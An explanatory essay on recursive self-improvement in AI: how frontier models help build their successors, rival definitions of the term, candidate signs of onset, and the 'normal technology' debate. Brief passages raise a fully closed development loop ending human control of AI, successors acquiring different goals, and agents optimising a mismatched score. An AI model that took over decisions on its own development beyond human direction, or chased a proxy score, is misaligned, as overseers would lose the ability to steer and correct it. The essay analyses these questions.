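# Recursive self-improvement: what would count as the onset of a different kind of technology

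## How AI systems are made and where self-improvement could enter

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps make better AI, which then helps make the next improvement. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Leading AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*.

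AI already helps to build AI, but observers disagree about whether this is the start of something new. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the disagreement. Some observers see the first cycles of Good's loop, while others see one more software tool, comparable to the spreadsheet that replaced paper. The sceptics have some historical support, since programmers have used programs to write programs since the first compilers, and the result was faster programming.

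Probably no single obvious event will mark the onset of recursive self-improvement. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen in one recognisable step, has in some sense already begun, and will take place almost entirely out of public view. To define an onset, we therefore have to say which change would count, and that requires some knowledge of how AI systems are made.

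### From raw text to a working agent

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. People, and increasingly AI systems, write the procedure that sets the weights rather than writing the weights themselves. Toner and colleagues divide this work between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power, and research engineers, who write code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. AI has advanced much further in the engineers' work than in the scientists'.

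Building an AI system starts with choices about data, architecture and objective. The data is mostly text and code, and the developer leerob writes in *Understanding AI* that cleaning it is much harder than scraping websites. The architecture is the layout of the network; all current frontier models use a design called the Transformer. The objective is the number that training lowers or raises, such as the error in predicting text. People at the companies make these choices, but AI does much of the work of carrying them out. For instance, models filter training data on a massive scale, which once required human judgement.

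In small experiments, AI agents alter the model's design. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a project called AutoResearch in which an agent edits the code that trains a model, including the architecture and the optimisation method. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) also notes that the data loading, a five-minute limit on training and the evaluator stay fixed. An evaluator is the test, score or judge used to decide whether to keep a proposed change.

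Next comes pretraining. The network works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next fragment, and after every batch the training program nudges the weights so as to make the error a little smaller. In its simplest form, one step looks like this:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the full set of weights after $k$ steps, $L$ measures the prediction error on a batch of data, $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training changes $\theta$, while the data, the definition of $L$, the step size and the update rule are set outside the training process. These four, together with the architecture, the tasks and the schedule, make up the training structure, which is everything that determines how a system learns.

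People decide when to start a large training run and what to put into it, while AI writes much of the code and helps keep runs going. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the incident and access to the computing cluster, and Claude isolated the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. AI does more of the work on smaller models. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, cites an OpenAI employee as saying that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that humans direct.

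Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains it to complete tasks. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a software bug. A program or another model scores the attempt, and an update to the weights makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers call the task, its setting and its scorer an environment. RL can bring large gains without a new pretrained model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training, the work that follows pretraining, and from more computing power for RL.

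Developers choose the mix of tasks and what earns a reward, but AI supplies more and more of the tasks and the grading. One employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new RL environments, far more than he could have made himself. *RSI Arena* (2026) had AI run the whole post-training stage. Ten frontier models, each acting as an autonomous research agent, post-trained the same base model for 144 hours on the same budget and chose which versions to submit for testing. The experimenters supplied the base model, the budget and the tests.

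Companies test, or evaluate, a new version of a model to decide whether it is better than the last. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and ratings from people who try the model. In *RSI Arena*, the model with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth of ten in the human ratings. If the goal is a model that people prefer, an agent working to raise the mathematics score would have been improving the wrong thing. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that every kind of self-improvement it covers works only as well as the signal it uses to judge success, whether that signal comes from a proof checker, from running the code or from another model's verdict. AI also plays a growing part in evaluation. Anthropic's figures on how often Claude succeeds in coding sessions, for example, come from using Claude as the judge.

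People decide on a model's release, but a company's own researchers often start using it before the public does, so it can start contributing to its successor before launch. Use of the model then produces new training data. In the second stage of *RSI Arena*, for example, each agent received the human comparisons involving its own model and had three more days to improve it.

A model alone only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, which some developers call a "harness", made up of the code, tools, prompts and memory around it. The scaffold carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results and calls the model again. Engineers design scaffolds, and some agents now edit their own. The survey's examples include the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that rewrites its own code. Because a scaffold is ordinary software, changes to it take effect without a training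 run.

People's main remaining role in all of these stages is to set the direction. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (November 2026) describes AI systems that, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 illustrates this division of work. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But humans had chosen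 the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Adjusting within a conversation and changing the weights

A model can appear to learn while its weights stay the same. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a function in her program has been renamed. The chatbot uses the new name for the rest of the conversation because her correction is now part of the text from which it computes each reply. In a new conversation, which doesn't include that text, it may well use the old name again. UT Austin's lecture slides *How models are made* list the belief that a good prompt teaches a model something it will remember next session as a common misunderstanding. Toner and colleagues count this inability to build up knowledge and skill from one task to the next among the weaknesses that limit AI's use in research.

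The scaffold can make the correction last by saving it in a file and loading that file at the start of every session. The system as a whole then behaves differently, although its weights stay the same. The company can also gather many such corrections and train on them, which changes the weights for every user of the new version. Since a lasting change doesn't require a change of weights, it helps to ask which of the two someone means when they call a system "self-improving".

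*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes how deep a change goes, using $h$ for the learned behaviour, $B$ for the choices and settings that govern learning, and $U$ for the procedure that revises those choices. Adding a note to a memory file changes $h$. A system changes $B$ when it alters the rules for selecting its own training examples, and $U$ when it rewrites its way of revising those rules. The paper includes a case in which an agent draws on its own corrected solutions and test results while the weights, $B$ and $U$ all stay fixed. This is a limited form of improvement, because the agent does not get better at improving.

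### A loop inside a system and a loop across a laboratory

With these pieces in place, there are two quite different spots where AI's contribution to AI could come round to its starting point.

Self-improvement could enter within a single AI system. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines RSI in this sense, as a system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system for further work and further improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this definition because the agent edits its own code and the edited agent does the next round of editing. Rounds can be short because nobody has to train a new model between them.

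Self-improvement could also happen across a laboratory, without any model changing itself. Model A writes training code, filters data and generates environments, which the laboratory uses to train model B. Model B then takes over the work on model C. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models RSI at this level, as a single system that includes both the models that do research and the processes that generate, evaluate, train and deploy their successors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the "self" in self-improvement purely structural, because the process refers back to itself whatever any single machine does. Gains can pass from one generation to the next through better code, designs or data, or through groups of agents that divide the labour.

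A weak form of the laboratory loop has been running for a while. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. But *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* distinguishes the autonomy of the models from "operational closure", a property of the whole development process. A highly autonomous workflow can have low closure if its outputs fail evaluation or never reach a successor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that reducing the effort in one stage may raise productivity without shortening the development cycle. At Anthropic, for example, human review of code became the bottleneck as Claude produced more of it.

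*RSI Arena* closes neither loop, despite its name. Its ten agents improved another model, and those agents, rather than the improved model, also ran the training in the second stage. The improvement was repeated, but the agents doing it did not change. The same is true of AutoResearch unless the better training code is used to train the agent's own successor. For such cases, the newsletter Turing Post usefully suggests separating what is being improved from the decisions the AI gets to make.

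Evidence about one loop is weak evidence about the other. A high share of AI-written code at Anthropic is evidence about the laboratory loop, but the share would be just as high if no model influenced its own learning. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold on a university's computers demonstrates a loop inside a system, but it may not change the industry's pace at all.

### Two candidate signs of onset

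One proposal looks for the onset in the mechanism and takes adaptivity as its sign. Adaptivity is a system's capacity to make lasting changes, on its own initiative, to how it learns or what it learns. In the equation for pretraining, the update changes $\theta$, and people with AI assistance decide everything else. An adaptive system would also change the data, the objective and perhaps the learning rule. If a researcher tells an agent to find a better optimiser for the next model and the agent finds one, that is automation of AI research and may be very valuable, but it isn't adaptivity, because the researcher decided to change how the model learns.

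The rival proposal uses self-sustaining acceleration as its sign, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips needs 12 months to produce each equal step in capability. If a good coding agent cuts the interval to six months and it stays there, progress is twice as fast but no longer accelerating. If every step instead makes the next one quicker, so that the intervals run 12 months, then nine, then seven, then five and a half, the laboratory shows the sign for as long as the intervals keep shortening. Real laboratories keep buying chips, which can also speed up progress, so a record of quickening progress can't by itself show which case applies.

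Few people dispute that AI assists AI research, but that alone establishes neither adaptivity nor acceleration. Adaptivity belongs mainly to the loop inside a system and acceleration to the loop across a laboratory, so either could occur without the other. A small system might rewrite its own learning rule, gain a few points on a test and then stop improving. A laboratory's development cycles might keep getting shorter even if its models never change their own weights.

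## What "recursive self-improvement" means

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave reports on recursive self-improvement that look contradictory because the companies used the term differently. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of proposals for US legislation, reports early signs of it in today's systems, meaning only that AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic reported the same speedup but wrote that "we are not there yet", because it reserved the term for an AI system able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

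Most uses of the term fit one of four definitions: any feedback, improving the improver, self-sustaining acceleration, and full autonomy.

### Four definitions and where they came from

The loosest definition, any feedback, requires only that a more capable AI helps in some way to make AI better. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk among the people who use the term this way. The programmer Willison (2026) similarly describes RSI as AI systems helping to train their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity could count as contributing to its own improvement. For example, a hammer would qualify if a smith used it to forge a better one.

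The term originally had a narrower meaning. Cunningham and colleagues credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it, and plausibly with coining it, in texts from 2001 and 2008 that extended Good's argument. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reproduces a 2007 passage in which Yudkowsky describes a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. He expected true recursive self-improvement only once such a program had considerable general intelligence. In 2008 he wrote that the recursion comes from giving an AI the job of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. Under this definition, the AI must improve the same system that it uses to make improvements.

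*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes recursive self-improvement from two lesser abilities, self-modification and self-improvement. Self-modification changes a program without making it better, as when a computer virus rewrites its code to escape detection. Self-improvement makes a program better at its task, usually by tuning its parameters against a fixed measure of success. The gains start large and then shrink, and the underlying algorithm stays roughly the same. Recursive self-improvement requires that the system "gets better at getting better". Buying more memory doesn't count, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself, but engineering a faster type of memory would. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015.

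He also expected such a system to escape diminishing returns, but that doesn't follow from the definition. The remaining discoveries could get harder faster than the AI gets better at research, and then each round of improvement would bring less than the last.

A stricter definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires the acceleration to sustain itself. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert goes further in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects. He reserves the term for a closed loop in which each generation of models brings a bigger improvement than the last and friction never reduces the gains. He doubts that this will happen. He agrees that models are becoming central to AI development, but he calls the process "lossy self-improvement" and expects the trend to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

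Anthropic's June essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as full autonomy. Press versions are often softer. Fortune (2026) describes models that design and build the next generation "with little human intervention", without saying how little. The strict definitions also differ. Favaro and Clark refer to a system *capable* of developing its successor alone, whereas Cunningham and colleagues restate their definition as a technology that *has* fully automated its own improvement. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants people to remain part of the loop. A laboratory that took his advice might one day have a model able to build its successor unaided and never let it do so. RSI would have begun there if the definition requires only the ability, but not if it requires actual use.

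Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes two senses in *Import AI 460*: a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the AI companies. He thinks the prosaic version has started at Anthropic, and his main evidence is an eightfold rise in the amount of code merged in 2026 compared with 2021–2024. He calls this suggestive and not conclusive, which seems right. More code shows that AI helps, which satisfies the any-feedback definition, but it doesn't show that gains are compounding, with each leading to further gains. Anthropic also concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

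### Five cases

The table below applies each definition to the same five examples to make the definitions easier to compare. Two of the examples aren't AI, so for those, "AI" in the definitions means "the technology in question".

| Case | Any feedback | Improving the improver | Self-sustaining acceleration | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler that compiles itself | Yes | No | No | No |
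| Chips used to design chips | Yes | Yes, if human designers count as part of the improver | No | No |
| Automated hyperparameter search | Only if the tuned model helps with later improvements | No | No | No |
| A laboratory whose code is mostly written by its model | Yes | Yes, if human researchers count as part of the improver | Not on a September 2026 estimate | No |
| A model that trains its successor unaided | Yes, if the successor carries on the work | Only if the successor is the better trainer | Not necessarily | Yes |

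A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions a machine can run, and a good one makes those instructions run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, programmers can run it on its own code. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass yields an improvement of perhaps 20%, the second 3%, and later passes nothing. The faster compiler applies the same optimisations as before, only more quickly, so it soon runs out of improvements to make.

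Chips are a better example of recursive self-improvement, because engineers design them with software that runs on existing chips, and a faster chip lets them simulate more designs. But the improvement doesn't accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1% rise in the level of the technology raises the flow of new improvements by well under 1%. Steady progress has therefore required an ever larger research effort.

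Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the size of each step in the weight update. A search program tries many values and keeps the best. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, treats neural architecture search, a related method for finding network designs, as an early version of letting AI decide what to vary in an experiment. But the search doesn't change the search program itself. Yampolskiy, borrowing from Yudkowsky, calls this non-recursive optimisation, in which one component optimises another. So a technique that sounds like AI improving AI can fail even the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement, unless someone uses the tuned model to make the next improvement. Such methods also have a modest record. Lambert recalls "immense hype" about them during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, and says it never changed his job.

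People argue about the laboratory case. Newer models seem to be better improvers, at least on narrow tasks. With each release, Anthropic asks its model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and doesn't carry over to real training runs, but the comparison between models still holds. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would require a one-unit gain in model capability, measured on an index from the research group Epoch AI, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is growing. The requirement of full autonomy is more clearly unmet, because people still choose the goals.

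A model that trains its successor without human help meets the full-autonomy definition but may not meet any other demanding definition. If the successor is no better at training models than its parent was, the laboratory has replaced its staff but progresses at the same pace. Cunningham and colleagues argue that full autonomy need not lead to Good's intelligence explosion either, because ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short. Progress might also accelerate before full autonomy, while people still set the laboratory's direction.

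Under the any-feedback definition, RSI is ancient if the term covers all technology, and some years old if it covers only AI. Self-sustaining acceleration is still in the future if the 9% estimate is roughly right, though its authors don't rule it out soon. Full autonomy is also in the future. In May 2026, Clark put the chance of it at 60% or more by the end of 2028. He did not expect it in 2026, though he thought a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. Improving the improver is harder to place in time. It is happening now if the improver can include people. If a program has to manage alone, agents that edit their own code already exist, but whether the edits make them better at editing is an open question.

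Researchers are already studying recursive self-improvement (RSI), though they haven't agreed on when it begins. The machine-learning conference ICLR held a workshop on "AI with Recursive Self-Improvement" in 2026, and ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026) lists a talk there on whether agents can automate post-training. In the forum thread *Sparks of RSI?*, one participant sees the first sparks in agents that improve themselves in loops with little prompting. Another replies that improvement which never goes far beyond present civilisation shouldn't count as RSI at all. The first compares this to saying that sparks are not wildfires, which is true but little help to someone standing in a dry forest. They disagree less about what the agents can do than about whether the term should cover the early stages of the process.

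### Is there a "self"?

Another complaint is that the word "self" is wrong under every definition. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what it refers to. Any improvement loop needs a signal for what counts as better, and something has to produce that signal and change it when it stops being useful. He argues that models can't currently do this equally well at every layer of their own design. Left to themselves, many copies of one trained model tend to converge on the same ideas. He cites a summer 2026 study in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the apparatus for an experiment, but they did not respond to feedback or abandon approaches that had clearly failed. This is good evidence that people still supply an essential part of the loop, but not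 that they always must.

The term "self-improvement" is also hard to apply when a system builds a successor. If model A trains model B from scratch, A itself doesn't improve. Yampolskiy pointed out in 2015 that no obvious "self" remains when a system replaces most of its code from one generation to the next, and he suggested reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid the puzzle. He was also reluctant to call it self-improvement when human scientists use better tools to build better AI, because the scientists themselves stay the same. He classed such cases as "indirect".

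The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes two kinds by whether the same system persists. In "easy RSI", AIs replace human AI researchers and develop better AIs. In "hard RSI", a system changes its own architecture and keeps its memories and goals. The author thinks hard RSI may be impossible for neural networks, but also that it would avoid the danger of creating a successor with different goals. One reply asks how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor. Companies blur the two. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), OpenAI claimed when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 that the model had helped to engineer itself. The passage it quotes mentions early versions of the model and the researchers whose projects it sped up, so "itself" must refer to several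 versions.

*From AGI to ASI* gives the usual reply, that the "self" is purely structural. A government department can reform itself even if every official who began the reform retires before it is finished. In the same way, a laboratory can improve itself through a series of models, and its staff are part of the "self".

I think that answers the objection, because no individual model has to survive for the process to be recursive. But the chip industry also has a self in this sense, so the word "self" no longer helps identify anything new about AI. Anyone claiming that RSI has begun also has to say what the loop includes and whether people are part of it.

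### Why METR's economists avoid the term

Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR, say they chose not to use RSI in a technical sense because competing definitions had caused so much confusion. They want to forecast how capable AI systems will become, and for that purpose, how strongly each gain in capability contributes to the next matters far more than whether the process counts as RSI.

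Their paper with seven other economists therefore uses separate terms for things that "RSI" combines. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs become its inputs. Research is automatable once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, whether or not anyone replaces the researchers. They treat self-sustaining acceleration as a separate question, and use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. An acceleration could begin and then die out for lack of data or computing power, without becoming an explosion.

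A measure of acceleration clearly helps with forecasting, but it is less help to someone whose main worry is human control, because it doesn't show who makes the decisions. Human control is a prominent concern at OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) treats RSI as a matter of degree, ranging from "progress toward RSI" to "full RSI". It also stresses that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

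OpenAI also wants the law to require AI developers to track their progress towards RSI, and wants a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to work out how to measure it. But by the definition in OpenAI's June proposals, any developer whose researchers work faster with AI has already achieved RSI. The centre would first have to decide whether to measure the speed of research or the number of decisions people still make.

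## What would make a technology different in kind

People who expect AI to become a different kind of technology often don't say what would make it different. Toner (2026) advises anyone who predicts a "phase change" to name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why that milestone would do so. It also helps to say exactly what would change.

A regime change is a change in the rules by which a process develops, as distinct from faster movement under the same rules. For a technology, the rule might look like this:

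$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A, L, C)$$

Here $A$ is the level of the technology, $L$ is the human research effort, $C$ is the computing power available for research, and $f$ is the rule that gives the speed of progress for any combination of the three. If a company doubles its research staff and $A$ rises faster by the amount that $f$ predicts, the regime is the same. If the predictions from $f$ are still consistently wrong when the true values of $A$, $L$ and $C$ are used, the rule has changed. Rules always drift a little, so it makes sense to count a change as a new regime only if it alters what limits progress, or its long-run shape, such as a shift from steady growth to acceleration. The writer Vernor Vinge had a similar idea in 1993, when he called the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded" (quoted in Cunningham).

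Acceleration alone doesn't prove a regime change. Suppose the rule has been $dA/dt = A^2$ from the beginning. Each doubling of $A$ then takes half as long as the one before, and someone who had watched only the slow early years would mistake the later growth for a change in the rule.

### Level, rate and mechanism

People often use evidence for one of three separate claims to support another: that a technology has reached a new level of ability, that it is progressing at a new rate, or that its progress comes from a new mechanism.

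The claim about level is that a system can do things its predecessors could not. AI-built mathematical proofs support it, and *From AGI to ASI* mentions one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The claim fails if an older model can do the same work with more attempts, or if the jump comes from how the task is scored. Scoring can make a smooth improvement in skill look like a jump. If a task has ten steps and counts as solved only when every step is right, a model that improves from 80% to 95% accuracy on each step goes from solving about 11% of such tasks to about 60%.

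A technology can advance enormously without becoming different in kind. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that each year better chips multiply the computing power available for AI by 1.5, growing investment multiplies it by 2.5, and more efficient algorithms add the equivalent of another factor of three. Together, these multiply effective computing power by roughly ten a year. If the same trends continued for another decade, it would grow by a factor of ten billion.

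A new rate means that equal steps of progress take less time than they used to, and keep doing so. Salvaggio reports that METR, in a study commissioned by Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much last year as they would earlier have risen in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. A claim about rate is wrong if the old trend soon returns. The further claim that the regime has changed is also wrong if extra inputs explain the speed. For example, if investment in chips began to grow fivefold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the yearly factor would double with no change in how research works.

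Self-sustaining acceleration is a claim about rate, but adaptivity is a claim about mechanism, or what produces the improvements, so speed is poor evidence for or against it. The best test is to have a laboratory's researchers stop choosing which changes to make. If useful changes to the training process keep coming, something else is choosing them. If the useful changes stop, or if someone can trace them back to instructions from the staff, the improvements still depend on the old mechanism.

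### Precedents in physics, evolution and economics

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago withdrew a control rod in stages from a pile of uranium and graphite. After each of the earlier stages the neutron count rose and then levelled off, but after the last it kept rising. Neutrons were still splitting uranium nuclei and releasing more neutrons, but the average number of new fissions that each fission set off (its reproduction number) had passed one. With an average of 0.99, a thousand fissions dwindle to about 370 after a hundred rounds, while with 1.01 they grow to about 2,700. A small change in a continuous quantity had made the pile behave in a different way, without any new mechanism.

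In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A bomb's explosion is unmistakable and its effects are immediate, and they expect neither to be true of AGI. They are probably right about the bomb, but Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor is a better comparison. Its first self-sustaining chain reaction produced about half a watt, too little to light an ordinary bulb, and his team could detect it only with instruments. A threshold can therefore matter a great deal without any immediate impact. The reactor still differs from AI in two ways. Uranium nuclei didn't get harder to split as the reaction grew, whereas research problems may get harder as AI improves, so a feedback loop in AI could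 cross the threshold and later fall back below it. AI progress also has no agreed unit of measurement comparable to Fermi's neutron counts.

Cultural learning is an example of a new mechanism. Genes pass from parents to children, and natural selection needs many generations to change them much. Once our ancestors could learn from one another, a useful discovery could spread within a lifetime, even to people unrelated to the discoverer. But the new mechanism did not speed up change right away. Toolmakers probably learned to make stone handaxes from each other, yet the design stayed much the same for over a million years. An observer who looked only at the speed of change would not have noticed that culture had begun.

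The economist Robin Hanson looks instead at the rate of economic growth. He divides history into modes: foraging, when the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years; farming, when it doubled roughly every thousand; and industry. In the 2008 essay that Cunningham quotes, he puts the present doubling time at about 15 years and suggests that after another such transition the economy might double in somewhere between a week and a month. Growth is roughly steady within each mode, so a new mode requires a jump in the rate but not continuing acceleration. The pattern rests on only two past transitions, and the early figures are rough. It also concerns the whole economy, whereas an AI laboratory might double its pace of research while barely changing world output.

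### Genes, culture and cooperation in AI

*From AGI to ASI* compares three mechanisms of recursive improvement in AI with three in human evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes an AI system's code, design or hardware. "Memetic" improvement, the counterpart of culture, uses things that AI systems produce and can reuse, such as proofs, software tools, notes and training data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, improved this way when it reached superhuman strength at chess by learning from games against itself while its design stayed fixed. "Cooperative" improvement comes from division of labour, in which specialists free up resources that the group reinvests in more specialists. In the paper's example, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even if he had every earlier physics text.

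The comparison with humans fails in several places. Human genes change so slowly that culture and cooperation account for most of our recent gains in ability. An AI system's code can change in an afternoon, so the equivalent of genetic change may matter far more for AI. Human culture doesn't enter our genes, but a laboratory can train one model's output into the weights of the next, which makes learning harder to distinguish from inheritance. Specialisation is also shallow in today's groups of agents, which are often copies of one general model with different prompts. They gain mainly from working in parallel. Finally, natural selection needed no designed test, because organisms that did badly left fewer descendants. AI systems need an evaluator, and *From AGI to ASI* describes the lack of good enough evaluation as one of the most plausible reasons why self-improvement might stall.

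None of the three mechanisms marks an onset by itself, because engineers have edited AI code, reused AI outputs and divided up the work for decades. A new mechanism would require AI systems to take over the decisions about what to change.

### The case for "normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is the best-known case against treating AI as exceptional. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to change society over decades. They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of applications, and adoption, because each has its own speed limits.

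Factories show why adoption can take so long. In his 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan recalls that owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after factories had rearranged their floors around power they could deliver anywhere and changed how they trained and hired workers. He expects a similar delay with AI. Coding agents speed up writing and debugging code, for example, but he estimates that these tasks were only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with.

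Narayanan also thinks it is ordinary for a technology to improve the tools used to build it. Since machine code, successive waves of programming technology have each raised productivity nearly tenfold, and employment in software engineering has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000. He argues that even the most ambitious form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI replaces the creativity of the whole worldwide research community, wouldn't remove limits outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for instance, may need 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of patients.

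In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because its effects would still spread slowly. This is a strong argument about the pace of social change, but it leaves open whether AI research itself could enter a new regime. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. *AGI is not a milestone* also allows that recursive self-improvement might cause some discontinuities in AI's impact.

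Narayanan has since made his position more specific. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could take over every well-defined research task without any phase change, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He cited software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code, which still need their engineers and have increased their output only moderately. But he made an exception for a fully closed loop, which he thinks could end human control of AI, and he thinks regulating it would be better than limiting computing power. So he treats a change of mechanism as important even without an explosion in capability.

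### The reply, and where the two sides agree

The main reply comes from the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that slow adoption by hospitals or courts matters little if AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt AI quickly. AI companies face few regulations and use their own latest models immediately, and the self-improvement loop would run inside them.

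The same critique also questions whether the world sets a fixed limit on how fast systems can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety restricted how fast developers could collect experience on the road. But teenagers learn to drive in a few months, which would mean the delay came from how much data AI systems need, and that could fall as they improve. This weakens the argument from past delays, though it doesn't show that AI will come to need as little data as a teenager, and needing less data wouldn't shorten a clinical trial.

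The two sides even disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. The AI Futures Project cites a finding that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites a survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The figures concern different uses, so both could be right. Slow early spread wouldn't settle whether AI is different in kind. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies.

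In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that AI would no longer be normal if companies developed and deployed such systems within a decade.

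The reason given for drawing the line at strong AGI fits the definition of a regime change. When AI automates part of a job today, people move to the parts that remain, and those parts limit the overall speed. Strong AGI would also be better than people at moving to the remaining parts, so human labour would stop being the limit.

The AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree about how closely the end of "normal" coincides with strong AGI. The AI 2027 team thinks the end of "normal" might come somewhat earlier, especially if AI takes a long time to get from matching the best people at most jobs to matching them at nearly all. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need long feedback from the real world, and that their framework might remain useful if strong AGI arrived gradually that way. One forecast the two groups shared has already failed. Both expected that AI would still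 be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 came well before then. That forecast was about AI's level of capability, and strong AGI as they define it is a much higher bar.

### Does a difference in kind need a date?

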